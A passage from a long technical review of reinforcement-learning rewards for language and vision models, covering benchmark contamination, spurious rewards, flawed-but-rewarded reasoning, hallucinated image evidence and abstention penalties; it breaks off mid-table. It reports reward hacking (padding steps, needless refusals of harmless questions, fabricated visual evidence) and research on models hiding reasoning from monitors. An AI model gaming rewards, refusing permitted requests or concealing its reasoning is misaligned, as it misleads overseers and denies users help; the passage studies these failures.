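Another explanation is that the model had seen the test questions before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newly released version of LiveMathBench, another set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none of the missing text word for word and answered 2% of the problems correctly.

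This resembles the blanked triangle problem, because the model answers correctly although the question is incomplete. Here the model often recalls the missing words themselves. A rule-based reward would give such an answer full credit, whether or not recall from training data counts as hallucination.

To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought small gains at most, which Wu and colleagues attribute to formatting. These gains faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding wrong answers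 instead of right ones quickly ruined performance.

They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500, but the experiment does not fully support this. The accurate reward gave partial credit for close answers, while the random reward was all or nothing, so the two differed in more than accuracy. The task also differs from MATH-500 in that writing a program helps little with long decimal arithmetic if the model has to work out the output itself. The failure of random rewards is therefore also consistent with the explanation based on habits.

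Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a yearly mathematics competition, are a closer comparison. On the 2024 problems, random and incorrect-label rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and the correct reward had a clear advantage. Each year has only 30 problems, but the pattern is what we would expect from contamination.

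Chen and colleagues object that random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's responses. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. Accuracy also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, possibly contaminated too, did not gain in the same way, which is evidence that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains. The Llama result does not clearly show that gains can occur without contamination, because Chen and colleagues note that both its base model and the stronger model show contamination on MATH-500.

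They propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do them less damage. If n of G responses are correct, random rewards cost those correct responses, on average,

n(G − n)/G

in total reward above the group's mean, compared with accurate rewards. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 3 if twelve are. But this loss is exactly what accurate rewards would have given the correct responses, so on average they are left with nothing. The loss is also 3 if only four responses are correct. The formula can help explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less during training, but not why it rises.

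### Evidence from inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training with incorrect labels, the correct MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo models, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that spurious training activates a shortcut from the question to a memorized answer.

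They traced the shortcut to particular layers, the successive stages in which the network processes its input. They treated questions as leaked if the model had answered them wrongly before spurious training and correctly afterwards. Restoring the original weights in parts of layers 18 to 20 lowered the trained model's accuracy on these MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%. Doing the same in layers 21 and 22 lowered it by only 6 points. On LiveMathBench, which they consider free of leakage, such changes left accuracy at 70%.

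They also weakened the effect without changing any weights, by training a detector on the activity in layer 19 and dampening 50 neurons there whenever it flagged a question as leaked. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, and the model lost 19 of its correct answers. It flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 LiveMathBench problems.

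The results suggest that training with spurious rewards relies on different mechanisms for familiar questions than for new ones. They don't show that every selected answer came from memory. In the layer experiments, the untrained model scored 78% on the selected MATH-500 questions, even though Yan and colleagues had chosen them because that model got them wrong, so chance or formatting may have caused many of the original errors. Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added.

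Accuracy rose slightly on the new questions in LiveMathBench, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute the gains to better-structured answers rather than memory.

### What random rewards would do with a blank image

Suppose a model almost always answers the triangle problem with the diagram blanked out as if it could see the diagram, and usually halves the remaining angle correctly. If clipping makes common tokens more likely, random rewards could strengthen both behaviors. The model would then do better with real diagrams, and might admit less often that an image is missing, even though no reward depended on whether its answer was right. Improvement after training on blanked images is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from being rewarded for invented details.

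Zhang and colleagues' format-only run on blank images is a partial control, and it produced a smaller gain than rewarding accuracy alone. But a format reward can't replace a random one as a control. Once all five responses have the right tags, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group, whereas random rewards keep changing the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards improved the MATH-500 score by 7.6 points more than format rewards did. Accuracy rewards on blank images might therefore beat format rewards without beating random ones.

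Random rewards could also do less for Qwen2.5-VL than for Qwen2.5-Math, though only an experiment can settle this. Zhang and colleagues penalized drift from the starting model, which would limit random movement, while Shao and colleagues used no such penalty.

### A fair random-reward control

The random reward should match the success rate of blind guessing rather than use a coin flip. With five responses per question, a coin flip would produce both a rewarded and an unrewarded response in about 94% of groups, compared with at most 33% for the smaller model's blind guesses. Even at a low rate, a random reward may have an effect. Shao and colleagues found that reward probabilities of 0.1%, 30%, 50% and 70% all eventually raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds.

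Matching the average rate is not enough either, since some answers are easier to guess than others. A simple solution is to calculate the real rewards for each question and shuffle them among its five responses. A group with one right answer would still have one advantage of +2 and four of −0.5, but the response that answers 70 would be no more likely to get the +2 than the one that answers 65. If a blind gain remained after the shuffle, it could not depend on rewarding right answers in particular. If it disappeared, rewarding right answers would matter, but researchers would still have to read the responses to find out whether those answers came from invented details or from the text.

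New test questions would help distinguish reasoning from memorized answers. The text of a Geometry3K problem may contain little more than "Find y", so a model may need the diagram to recognize the problem. Memorization could therefore explain why Ye and colleagues' blind-trained models improved when tested with real images but hardly at all with gray ones. Changing the numbers in a diagram would test this, because a model relying on memory would tend to give the old answer.

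### Which controls the blind-training studies ran

Zhang and colleagues did not include a random reward in their comparison. They trained only Qwen2.5-VL and tested it on public benchmarks. However, their majority-vote run on blank images did not use the answer key, and the model still improved, as Qwen2.5-Math did when trained with wrong labels.

Ye and colleagues' coordinate scenes supplied new questions. Blind training on them rewarded little except formatting and brought essentially no gain, so better formatting is not enough to improve performance on an unfamiliar visual task. A random reward might have had a different effect, but their main comparisons all base the reward on the answer key.

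They also tested two other model families without training them. Without the images, Google's Gemma-3 kept about three-quarters of its accuracy on open-ended ViRL39K questions, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Blind training would therefore have many right answers to reward in these models, but that doesn't show that the models would improve. Xiang and colleagues' physics experiments used Qwen3-VL, which is newer but still a Qwen model. Yan and colleagues found that the text model Qwen3-8B shows the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

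The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for its 2026 conference publication recommends testing several model families and using spurious rewards as a standard control. Until someone runs these tests with blank images, the claim that models learn from hallucinated trajectories has only limited support. Models improve after training on inputs that encourage them to invent missing information, but the main evidence that rewarding correct answers contributes to this improvement is the 2.04-point difference Zhang and colleagues found between accuracy and format rewards, with one run of each. That difference could come from problems the model solved from the text alone, without inventing anything.

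## Audits of the reasoning behind rewarded answers

Finding out how often rewarded answers rely on invented information requires reading the responses. A single training run can produce hundreds of thousands of them, and researchers usually have another language model read most of them. These audits mostly cover problems that include all the necessary information, so they can show what ordinary training rewards, but not what training on blank images does.

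Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, call a response a flawed positive if its final answer is correct but at least one of its steps is logically invalid. They collected responses with correct final answers to mathematics problems from three models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps. It found them in 20% to 40% of the responses, depending on which model wrote them.

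The judge also makes mistakes. On a test set of correct answers with known labels, it caught 90.8% of the flawed responses, and 85.1% of the responses it flagged were flawed. If it did equally well elsewhere, its false flags and missed flaws would nearly cancel out in the total, and a measured share of 30% would mean a true share of about 28%. But about one in seven flags would still be wrong. A 4-billion-parameter judge caught 97.9% of the flawed responses, but 30.6% of its flags were wrong. Such judges often flagged trivial issues like unsimplified fractions.

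### Flaws and inventions

A flawed positive need not contain an invented fact. In one problem from Ding and colleagues, Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set whose largest element is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to add up the elements of A. The correct set is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, which adds up to 55. The model miscounted Bob's sets, tried a few values and settled on the numbers from 1 to 10, which happen to add up to 55 too. It had all the information it needed and made nothing up about the problem.

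Another response is closer to the triangle problem. The model had to find three unknown numbers from facts about the roots of some equations, and it assumed that one of the roots was 1. The assumption is true, but proving it takes several steps that the model left out. Even this is not quite a hallucinated trajectory, because the value could be validly inferred from the given facts. The 20% to 40% figure measures bad mathematics that earns rewards, and an unknown portion of that involves invented information.

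### What training does to the share

When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct responses with flawed reasoning ("flawed positives") stayed at about 30%. When that share is constant, sound correct responses and flawed positives both become more common as accuracy rises. If accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, for example, the number of sound correct responses per 100 would rise from 14 to 42, and the number of flawed positives from 6 to 18. This is compatible with the theorem of Wen and colleagues, which predicts more correct reasoning overall but doesn't require flawed positives to decrease.

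The overall share of flawed positives can also stay constant while the share on each question falls. Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives were most common on questions the model rarely got right. As a model improves, it starts to answer harder questions correctly, which adds new flawed positives.

They interpret the same pattern as a sign that flawed positives are "stepping stones", which help a model reach correct answers before it can reason its way to them. But the pattern would appear even if flawed positives taught the model nothing. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 80% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time. If the model reasons soundly in a tenth of its responses to a question, 69% of its right answers are flawed, compared with only 3% if it reasons soundly in nine-tenths of them. Training results are better evidence for stepping stones. When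 Ding and colleagues gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first, though it later overtook the model trained with ordinary rewards.

A second audit of the same base model found a large decline in flaws. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude check 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, and it found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct ones. After GRPO, it found flaws in only 8% of the correct responses to test questions. The two papers used different judges, training problems and audited questions, and *Beyond Correctness* doesn't state that its two figures come from the same questions. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary rewards reduce the share of flawed positives or leave it unchanged, though neither audit found an increase.

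### Penalizing flawed positives

In *FAPO*, the penalty for flawed positives depends on how well the model is doing. A fully correct response gets a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. In a group of eight responses with one fully correct, two flawed and five wrong, the mean reward is −0.5. The flawed positives are above the mean, with an advantage of +0.71, so training makes them more likely. Later in training, the group might contain five fully correct, two flawed and one wrong. The mean is then +0.5 and the advantage of the flawed positives is −0.71, so training makes them less likely. Their advantage becomes negative once fully correct responses outnumber wrong ones.

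To detect flaws during training, Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from Qwen3-32B, which added less than 20% to the training time. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 54.8% on six benchmarks with the method and 51.0% without it. In runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, scores rose as the reward for flawed positives fell. Rewarding them like any other correct answer gave a score of 32.1, and lowering their reward to 1/3, 0 and −1/3 raised it to 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6. The paper's table lists the penalties for the first and last of these reductions as 1/3 and −1/3, but its formula gives penalties of 2/3 and 4/3, which produce the rewards stated here. If flawed positives are useful early on, training needs fewer of them than the default setting allows.

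The judge also found fewer flaws in the 32-billion-parameter model's correct answers:

| Benchmark | Judge, ordinary rewards | Judge, with penalty | People, ordinary rewards | People, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 42.0% | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The judge's figures are partly circular because Qwen3-32B supplied the labels for the detector that the model was trained to satisfy, and then graded the result. The human check avoids this problem, but the difference between 15 flawed answers out of 60 and 9 out of 60 could easily be chance. On GPQA-Diamond, in the last row, nearly half of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning even after the penalty. Its science questions are multiple choice, and guessing among a few options succeeds far more often than guessing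 a number.

Models have found ways to exploit rewards for the quality of each step, though such rewards seem more natural than a single penalty. When Ding and colleagues based the reward on the proportion of steps before the first error, the model wrote down only high-confidence steps and skipped the rest. When Ye, Yu and colleagues added the average score of all steps to the reward, the model padded its responses with repetitive steps. Its accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% under ordinary GRPO.

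Using the step scores only to choose which responses to train on gave better results. This method generates more responses than it needs and drops the correct ones whose steps score worst. It raised accuracy to 51.7%, and Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct responses instead of 8%. The filter is fairly weak. When it dropped half of the untrained model's correct responses, it removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, while dropping half at random would have removed 50%. By these figures, about 18% of the responses it kept were flawed, down from 26% before filtering.

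### Right answers from misread images

When a question includes an image, a model can also invent things that aren't in it. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on about 29,000 image questions and used the 32-billion-parameter version to judge its responses. They gave the judge the image and a complete worked solution, and it rejected responses with faulty reasoning even if their answers were correct.

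One question asks how many horses are in a picture of a pasture. The model correctly answers four, but it misses a light-colored pony on the far left and counts a nonexistent pink horse in the lower right corner, which it describes as "partially blocked by the fence". A reward based on the answer would have given this response full marks. This is a clear case of a hallucinated trajectory with an intact image, because the count relies on the invented horse.

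Another question shows two pairs of magnets and asks which pair has the stronger magnetic force. The model writes that a north pole faces a south pole in the first pair, although two south poles face each other. Its answer is still right because the second pair contains a larger magnet, and the question is about the strength of the force, not whether it attracts or repels. A judge looking for errors will reject both responses, but only the horse count depends on something the model made up.

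Over one pass through the training questions, the model wrote about 230,000 responses. The 32-billion-parameter judge and an even larger one agreed that 20,600 of them, or 8.9%, had a correct answer but faulty reasoning. Nearly half of all responses passed the full check, so the flagged ones make up roughly 15% of the correct answers. The true share may be higher, because the count includes only cases on which both judges agreed and because the training was already discouraging such responses. People checked 1,000 of the flagged responses and confirmed errors or hallucinations in 95.8%. Lu, Ma and colleagues don't say how many were inventions like the pink horse and how many were ordinary mistakes.

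They also tested how much a judge needs to know, using 30,000 of these responses:

| Judge | No reference | Correct answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 46.3% caught | 50.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 51.3% caught | 54.6% | 82.1% |

Both judges missed nearly half of the faulty responses when they had only the correct answer for reference. The advantage of the full solution is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the test contains only responses that the judges had already rejected and so excludes flaws that both overlook. It is also worrying that they let through 18% of the responses they had rejected earlier. The models wrote the reference solutions, so a solution that misreads the picture could lead the judge to reject a response that reads it correctly.

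Giving the judge only the final answer instead of the full solution lowered the trained model's average on eight benchmarks from 66.7% to 64.7%. A separate experiment used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate given responses, and varied the share of responses that had correct answers but faulty reasoning. With 30% faulty responses instead of none, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 77.0% on MathVista and from 63.1% to 61.3% on We-Math, and hardly changed on a test of high-resolution images. Faulty responses thus seem to be slightly worse training material. Neither experiment counted hallucinations in the trained model's responses.

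### Rewards that favor refusing

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, report much higher failure rates, but mostly of another kind. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and compared the rewards with the verdicts of a 235-billion-parameter judge model. In one example that is relevant here, a trained model answers a chart question correctly and earns a high reward, but supports its answer with fabricated visual evidence. They don't count how often this happened.

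Their main experiments are about safety questions, where the model should answer harmless requests about an image and refuse risky ones. The reward they call "outcome-only" doesn't compare an answer with a key. It checks whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot", and gives points according to the type of question:

| Question | Refusing | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
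| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

The reward also includes small adjustments for length and repetition. A model that can't tell whether a question is risky gets a higher reward by refusing when the probability of risk exceeds one-third. In the training set without ambiguous questions, 234 of the 649 (36%) were risky, so refusing every question earned more reward than answering every question.

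After the 2-billion-parameter model was trained with this reward, the judge classified 42.6% of its responses as reward hacking. The judge's instructions define hacking mainly as needless refusals, stock phrases and generic answers that ignore the question. The 42.6% is therefore not a rate of correct answers reached by luck, and it provides almost no evidence of how often rewarding correct answers also rewards invented reasoning.

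Yao and colleagues also looked at the responses that earned a higher reward than those of the model before reinforcement learning. In several settings, hacking was more common among these responses than among all responses. They conclude that reinforcement learning "actively creates" failures, but the comparison shows only that the reward favors them. The earlier model may have failed on the same questions and earned less for it. In a more convincing direct comparison, the judge preferred the earlier model's response to that of the 32-billion-parameter model trained with the outcome-only reward in 54.9% of cases. So a bad reward can make even a fairly large model worse, though this model learned to refuse.

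### Rewards that check the evidence

If a reward for the answer alone lets inventions through, an obvious remedy is to reward the evidence too. Yao and colleagues tried this in stages. They first added points for using words from a reference answer. They then added points for words from a list of things visible in the image, about 19 per picture, and a penalty for words found in neither the list nor the reference. The table shows the share of responses that the judge classified as hacking:

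| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With words from the reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With words from the image list as well | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Words from the reference answer helped a great deal, but the check on visual evidence made results slightly worse at every model size, probably because a model can earn the points by naming objects without using them. For example, "I cannot assist. The image contains knives" names the right object but fails to answer a harmless question about cutlery. The test set had 320 questions, so the increase for the smallest model amounts to only about seven responses, but chance is a less likely explanation because all four sizes changed in the same direction.

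For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the word list with a model that checked whether the response's claims were visible in the image. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether rewarding evidence helps depends on how reliable the check is. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reliability, because the task changed along with the check. The same model was also used to judge hacking, so some of the small improvement may come from the trained model learning to produce responses that this judge rates favorably.

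Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Ground What You See*, check the evidence indirectly. Their model writes a caption of the relevant parts of the image. A second language model, which can't see the image, then answers the question from the caption, and the caption earns a reward if the answer is correct. They report fewer hallucinations, although they changed two other parts of the training at the same time.

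This check fails in the same cases that produce hallucination-inductive rewards. If the model is given a blank image and writes the caption "angle A measures 40 degrees", the second model will correctly compute 70, and the first model will earn a second reward for an invented measurement. A correct answer shows that the caption contains enough information to reach the answer in the key, but not that the information came from the image. A caption that misreads the image usually leads to a wrong answer, so the method should catch most errors, but it will miss those that happen to lead to the right answer. Tasks built to require the image avoid this problem by making lucky answers so rare that little is left to check.

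### Hallucinations that people miss

Human readers don't catch every hallucination either. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 65 volunteers whether statements matched images. Five people judged each statement, with a limit of 20 seconds. Almost everyone notices that a cloudy sky isn't "clear and cloudless", but it is much harder to say whether a boat is "wooden". The researchers called a hallucination obvious if at least four of the five people spotted it, and elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the typical answer took more than 12 seconds.

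Pang and colleagues then trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions about such statements. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. A wrong answer received a penalty that grew with the share of people who had also been wrong, and the training raised or lowered all penalties to keep the total risk near a target. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the size of the penalty, so they only subtracted the mean when calculating advantages.

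Compared with a reward for accuracy alone, the new reward improved accuracy on elusive hallucinations by 5.78 to 9.72 percentage points. It doesn't examine the reasoning, so a lucky answer still earns the full reward. It differs from the accuracy reward only in that it penalizes errors on hard-to-check questions more heavily.

Pang and colleagues also tested how easily people notice the hallucinations that remain after training. Ten people each judged 100 hallucinated sentences per model, taken from image descriptions by versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. They detected 70.0% of the untrained model's hallucinations, 60.0% after training for accuracy alone and 77.2% after training with the new reward. The drop to 60.0% may have happened because training for accuracy removed a larger share of the obvious hallucinations than of the elusive ones, and not because the model learned to hide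 its mistakes. On the test questions, this training removed 58% of the errors about obvious hallucinations but only 36% of those about elusive ones. If the descriptions improved in the same way, the remaining hallucinations would be harder to spot on average.

Pang and colleagues also measured invention directly before and after reinforcement learning, which is rarely done. They counted how many image descriptions mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. After training for accuracy alone, the share fell from 36.8% to 34.2%, from 33.4% to 30.4% and from 29.6% to 28.8% in the three models. These falls are small, but they are evidence against the idea that rewarding final answers generally makes models invent more. But the training questions were about spotting and correcting false statements, and their images were intact. Training on questions that reward guessing might have a different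 effect.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Even a perfect judge could assess only the reasoning a model writes, which may not be how the model reached its answer. A model that recalls an answer can justify it afterward with flawless reasoning or with reasoning that relies on an invented angle. An audit would pass the flawless reasoning even though it played no part in finding the answer.

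This problem is growing as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In some of its tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some changes came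 faster than they had expected.

The audited models are far smaller than GPT-6 Astra and can do less without writing. But in the experiments described earlier that cut reasoning short, the text often made little difference to trained models' answers, so the audited models' written reasoning may not have produced their answers either. Researchers could test this on individual responses by changing the invented angle from 40 to 50 degrees and letting the model continue. It would answer 65 if it was using the angle, and still answer 70 if the answer came from somewhere else. None of these audits included such a test.

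Rewarding the response reinforces the sentence about the 40-degree angle whether or not the model relied on it to reach the answer.

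## Unanswerable questions and rewards for saying "I don't know"

Researchers can avoid most of the difficulties of judging a model's reasoning by using unanswerable questions. If a problem leaves out a fact needed to solve it, any definite answer is unfounded, whatever steps led to it. Researchers then only have to count how often the model abstains before and after training.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) produced such questions by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition mathematics problems. In one original, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. The rewritten version doesn't give the starting number, so 7 is only one of several possible answers. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed there were originally 18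 numbers, which nothing in the problem implies, and answered 37. Other rewrites made a condition vague or contradictory, or removed the question itself. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and found that about 87% were unanswerable as intended. The team used 246 rewrites that people had verified for testing.

They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the original problems. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, a predecessor of GRPO that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. Every question included an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the problems in UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, before this training and on 8% afterwards. The other models also abstained less after training.

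### Why the abstentions disappeared

The standard training contained no deliberately unanswerable problems, so models had no missing conditions to make up and were never rewarded for answering such a problem. Training discouraged abstaining on solvable problems, where a correct answer earns more reward, and the models then abstained less on unanswerable problems too. This result therefore doesn't prove that rewarding invented answers makes models invent more.

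Shi and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning can lead to more unfounded answers, but it didn't involve hallucination-inductive rewards. It shows that not rewarding abstention can be enough. With a blank image, a model that invents the missing details would also be rewarded whenever its answer happened to match the answer key, which would further discourage abstaining. One could measure the effect of these lucky rewards by training on the rewritten blackboard problem with 7 still in the answer key and comparing the result with training on the original.

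### Making a tenth of the problems unanswerable

Shi and colleagues also trained the models with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable rewrites, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares the two kinds of training. Its accuracy columns are simple averages over five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable problems, standard | Same, with mixture | Accuracy, standard | Same, with mixture |
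|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 53.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 33.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 49.4% | 47.2% |

Three of the models learned to abstain on most unanswerable problems but lost 2.0 to 3.6 points of accuracy on answerable ones. The loss varied by benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at 72% on MATH-500 but fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

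The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data, when its abstention rate on them jumped to about 90%. It probably abstained so rarely at first that training had few abstentions to reward. But training on 50% unanswerable problems lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on answerable ones from about 55% to 45%.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, because the effect carried over to SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of these questions after training on the mixture, compared with 9% after standard training. However, all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so the results don't rule out that the model was declining nearly every factual question, which would also produce a score of 99%.

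The method requires someone to know in advance which training problems are unanswerable, and it can't help with questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. A penalty for wrong answers covers both kinds of question.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, answering earns on average

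p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

This is more than the 0 for abstaining when

p > L/(1 + L).

With L = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with L = 3 if it is more than 75% likely. If it is right with probability p, abstaining is better when the penalty L exceeds p/(1 − p). This threshold is about 2.3 for a model that is right 70% of the time, but only 0.11 for one that is right 10% of the time. The smaller of Zhang and colleagues' models answered 7.6% of blanked geometry problems correctly, so a penalty of just over 0.08 would have made abstaining better than guessing on average.

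A penalty doesn't stop training from reinforcing lucky answers. Take five responses to the triangle problem with a blank image. One invents 40 degrees and answers 70, one abstains and three give wrong answers. With L = 1, the rewards are 1, 0, −1, −1 and −1, which give these advantages:

| Response | Without a penalty | With L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Invents 40 degrees, answers 70 | +2 | +1.75 |
| Abstains | −0.5 | +0.5 |
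| Each of three wrong answers | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The lucky invention is still reinforced the most, but the advantages of the four responses that invent an angle now add up to −0.5 instead of +0.5. The group's combined update therefore favors abstaining over inventing.

### The argument for changing the scores

Kalai and colleagues made the best-known recent case for penalties. Their explanation of hallucination starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They prove that producing only valid statements is in a sense harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. Roughly, a pretrained model produces errors at least twice as often as it misclassifies statements on a test that is half valid and half invalid. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once,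 the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen enough because developers choose models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Adding a few hallucination tests wouldn't change this, so they want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention.

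In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the scoring rule in each question. The rule can instead offer partial credit for abstaining, because a penalty of L for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as a credit of L/(1 + L). They tested the proposal on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried to reduce hallucination by having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed.

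Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had never answered, even though the questions included the penalty.

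These results concern which methods a developer has reason to adopt. They don't show what happens when the penalty becomes the training reward.

### Training with a penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They compared it with a two-way reward that also gives −1 for abstaining. The questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and the model answered either from memory or with retrieved documents. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were:

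| Setting | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| From memory | Two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| From memory | Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| With documents | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| With documents | Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| With documents | Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

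When the model answered from memory, the two-way reward eliminated abstentions. They fell by 15.4 points, while correct answers rose by 2.7 points and wrong answers by 12.7. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a small improvement. With documents, the same reward also removed nearly all abstentions but slightly reduced errors, so rewarding only correct answers doesn't always produce more false ones.

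The three-way reward cut errors by more than half in both settings. With documents, it also raised accuracy above the untrained model's, though not as much as the two-way reward did. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained with the two-way reward nearly always gave a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost more accuracy. When it answered CRAG questions from memory, its error rate was 8.7% instead of 48.1%, but its correct answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9%.

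Wei and colleagues also tested rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, which move the break-even probability from 50% to 25% and 75%, respectively. The model abstained on 15.4% of the questions with a reward of −0.5, 24.0% with 0 and 33.7% with +0.5, while its errors fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. They conclude that 0 gives the best balance, but they measure balance as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 for abstaining trains the model to maximize.

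### Paying abstention as much as a correct answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward called Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"). The reward is 1 if a second language model finds no contradiction between the response and relevant web pages, and 0 otherwise. A response of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always gets the full reward.

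Under this scheme, no answer can earn more than abstaining, and an uncertain answer earns less on average. A model that cared only about the reward could abstain on everything. The penalty for drifting from the starting model has to prevent this, and with a moderate setting it did. On two sets of short questions, PopQA and GPQA, training cut Qwen3-8B's average error rate from 60.6% to 27.6%:

| Question set | Abstained after training | Accuracy when answering, before | Same, after |
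|---|---|---|---|
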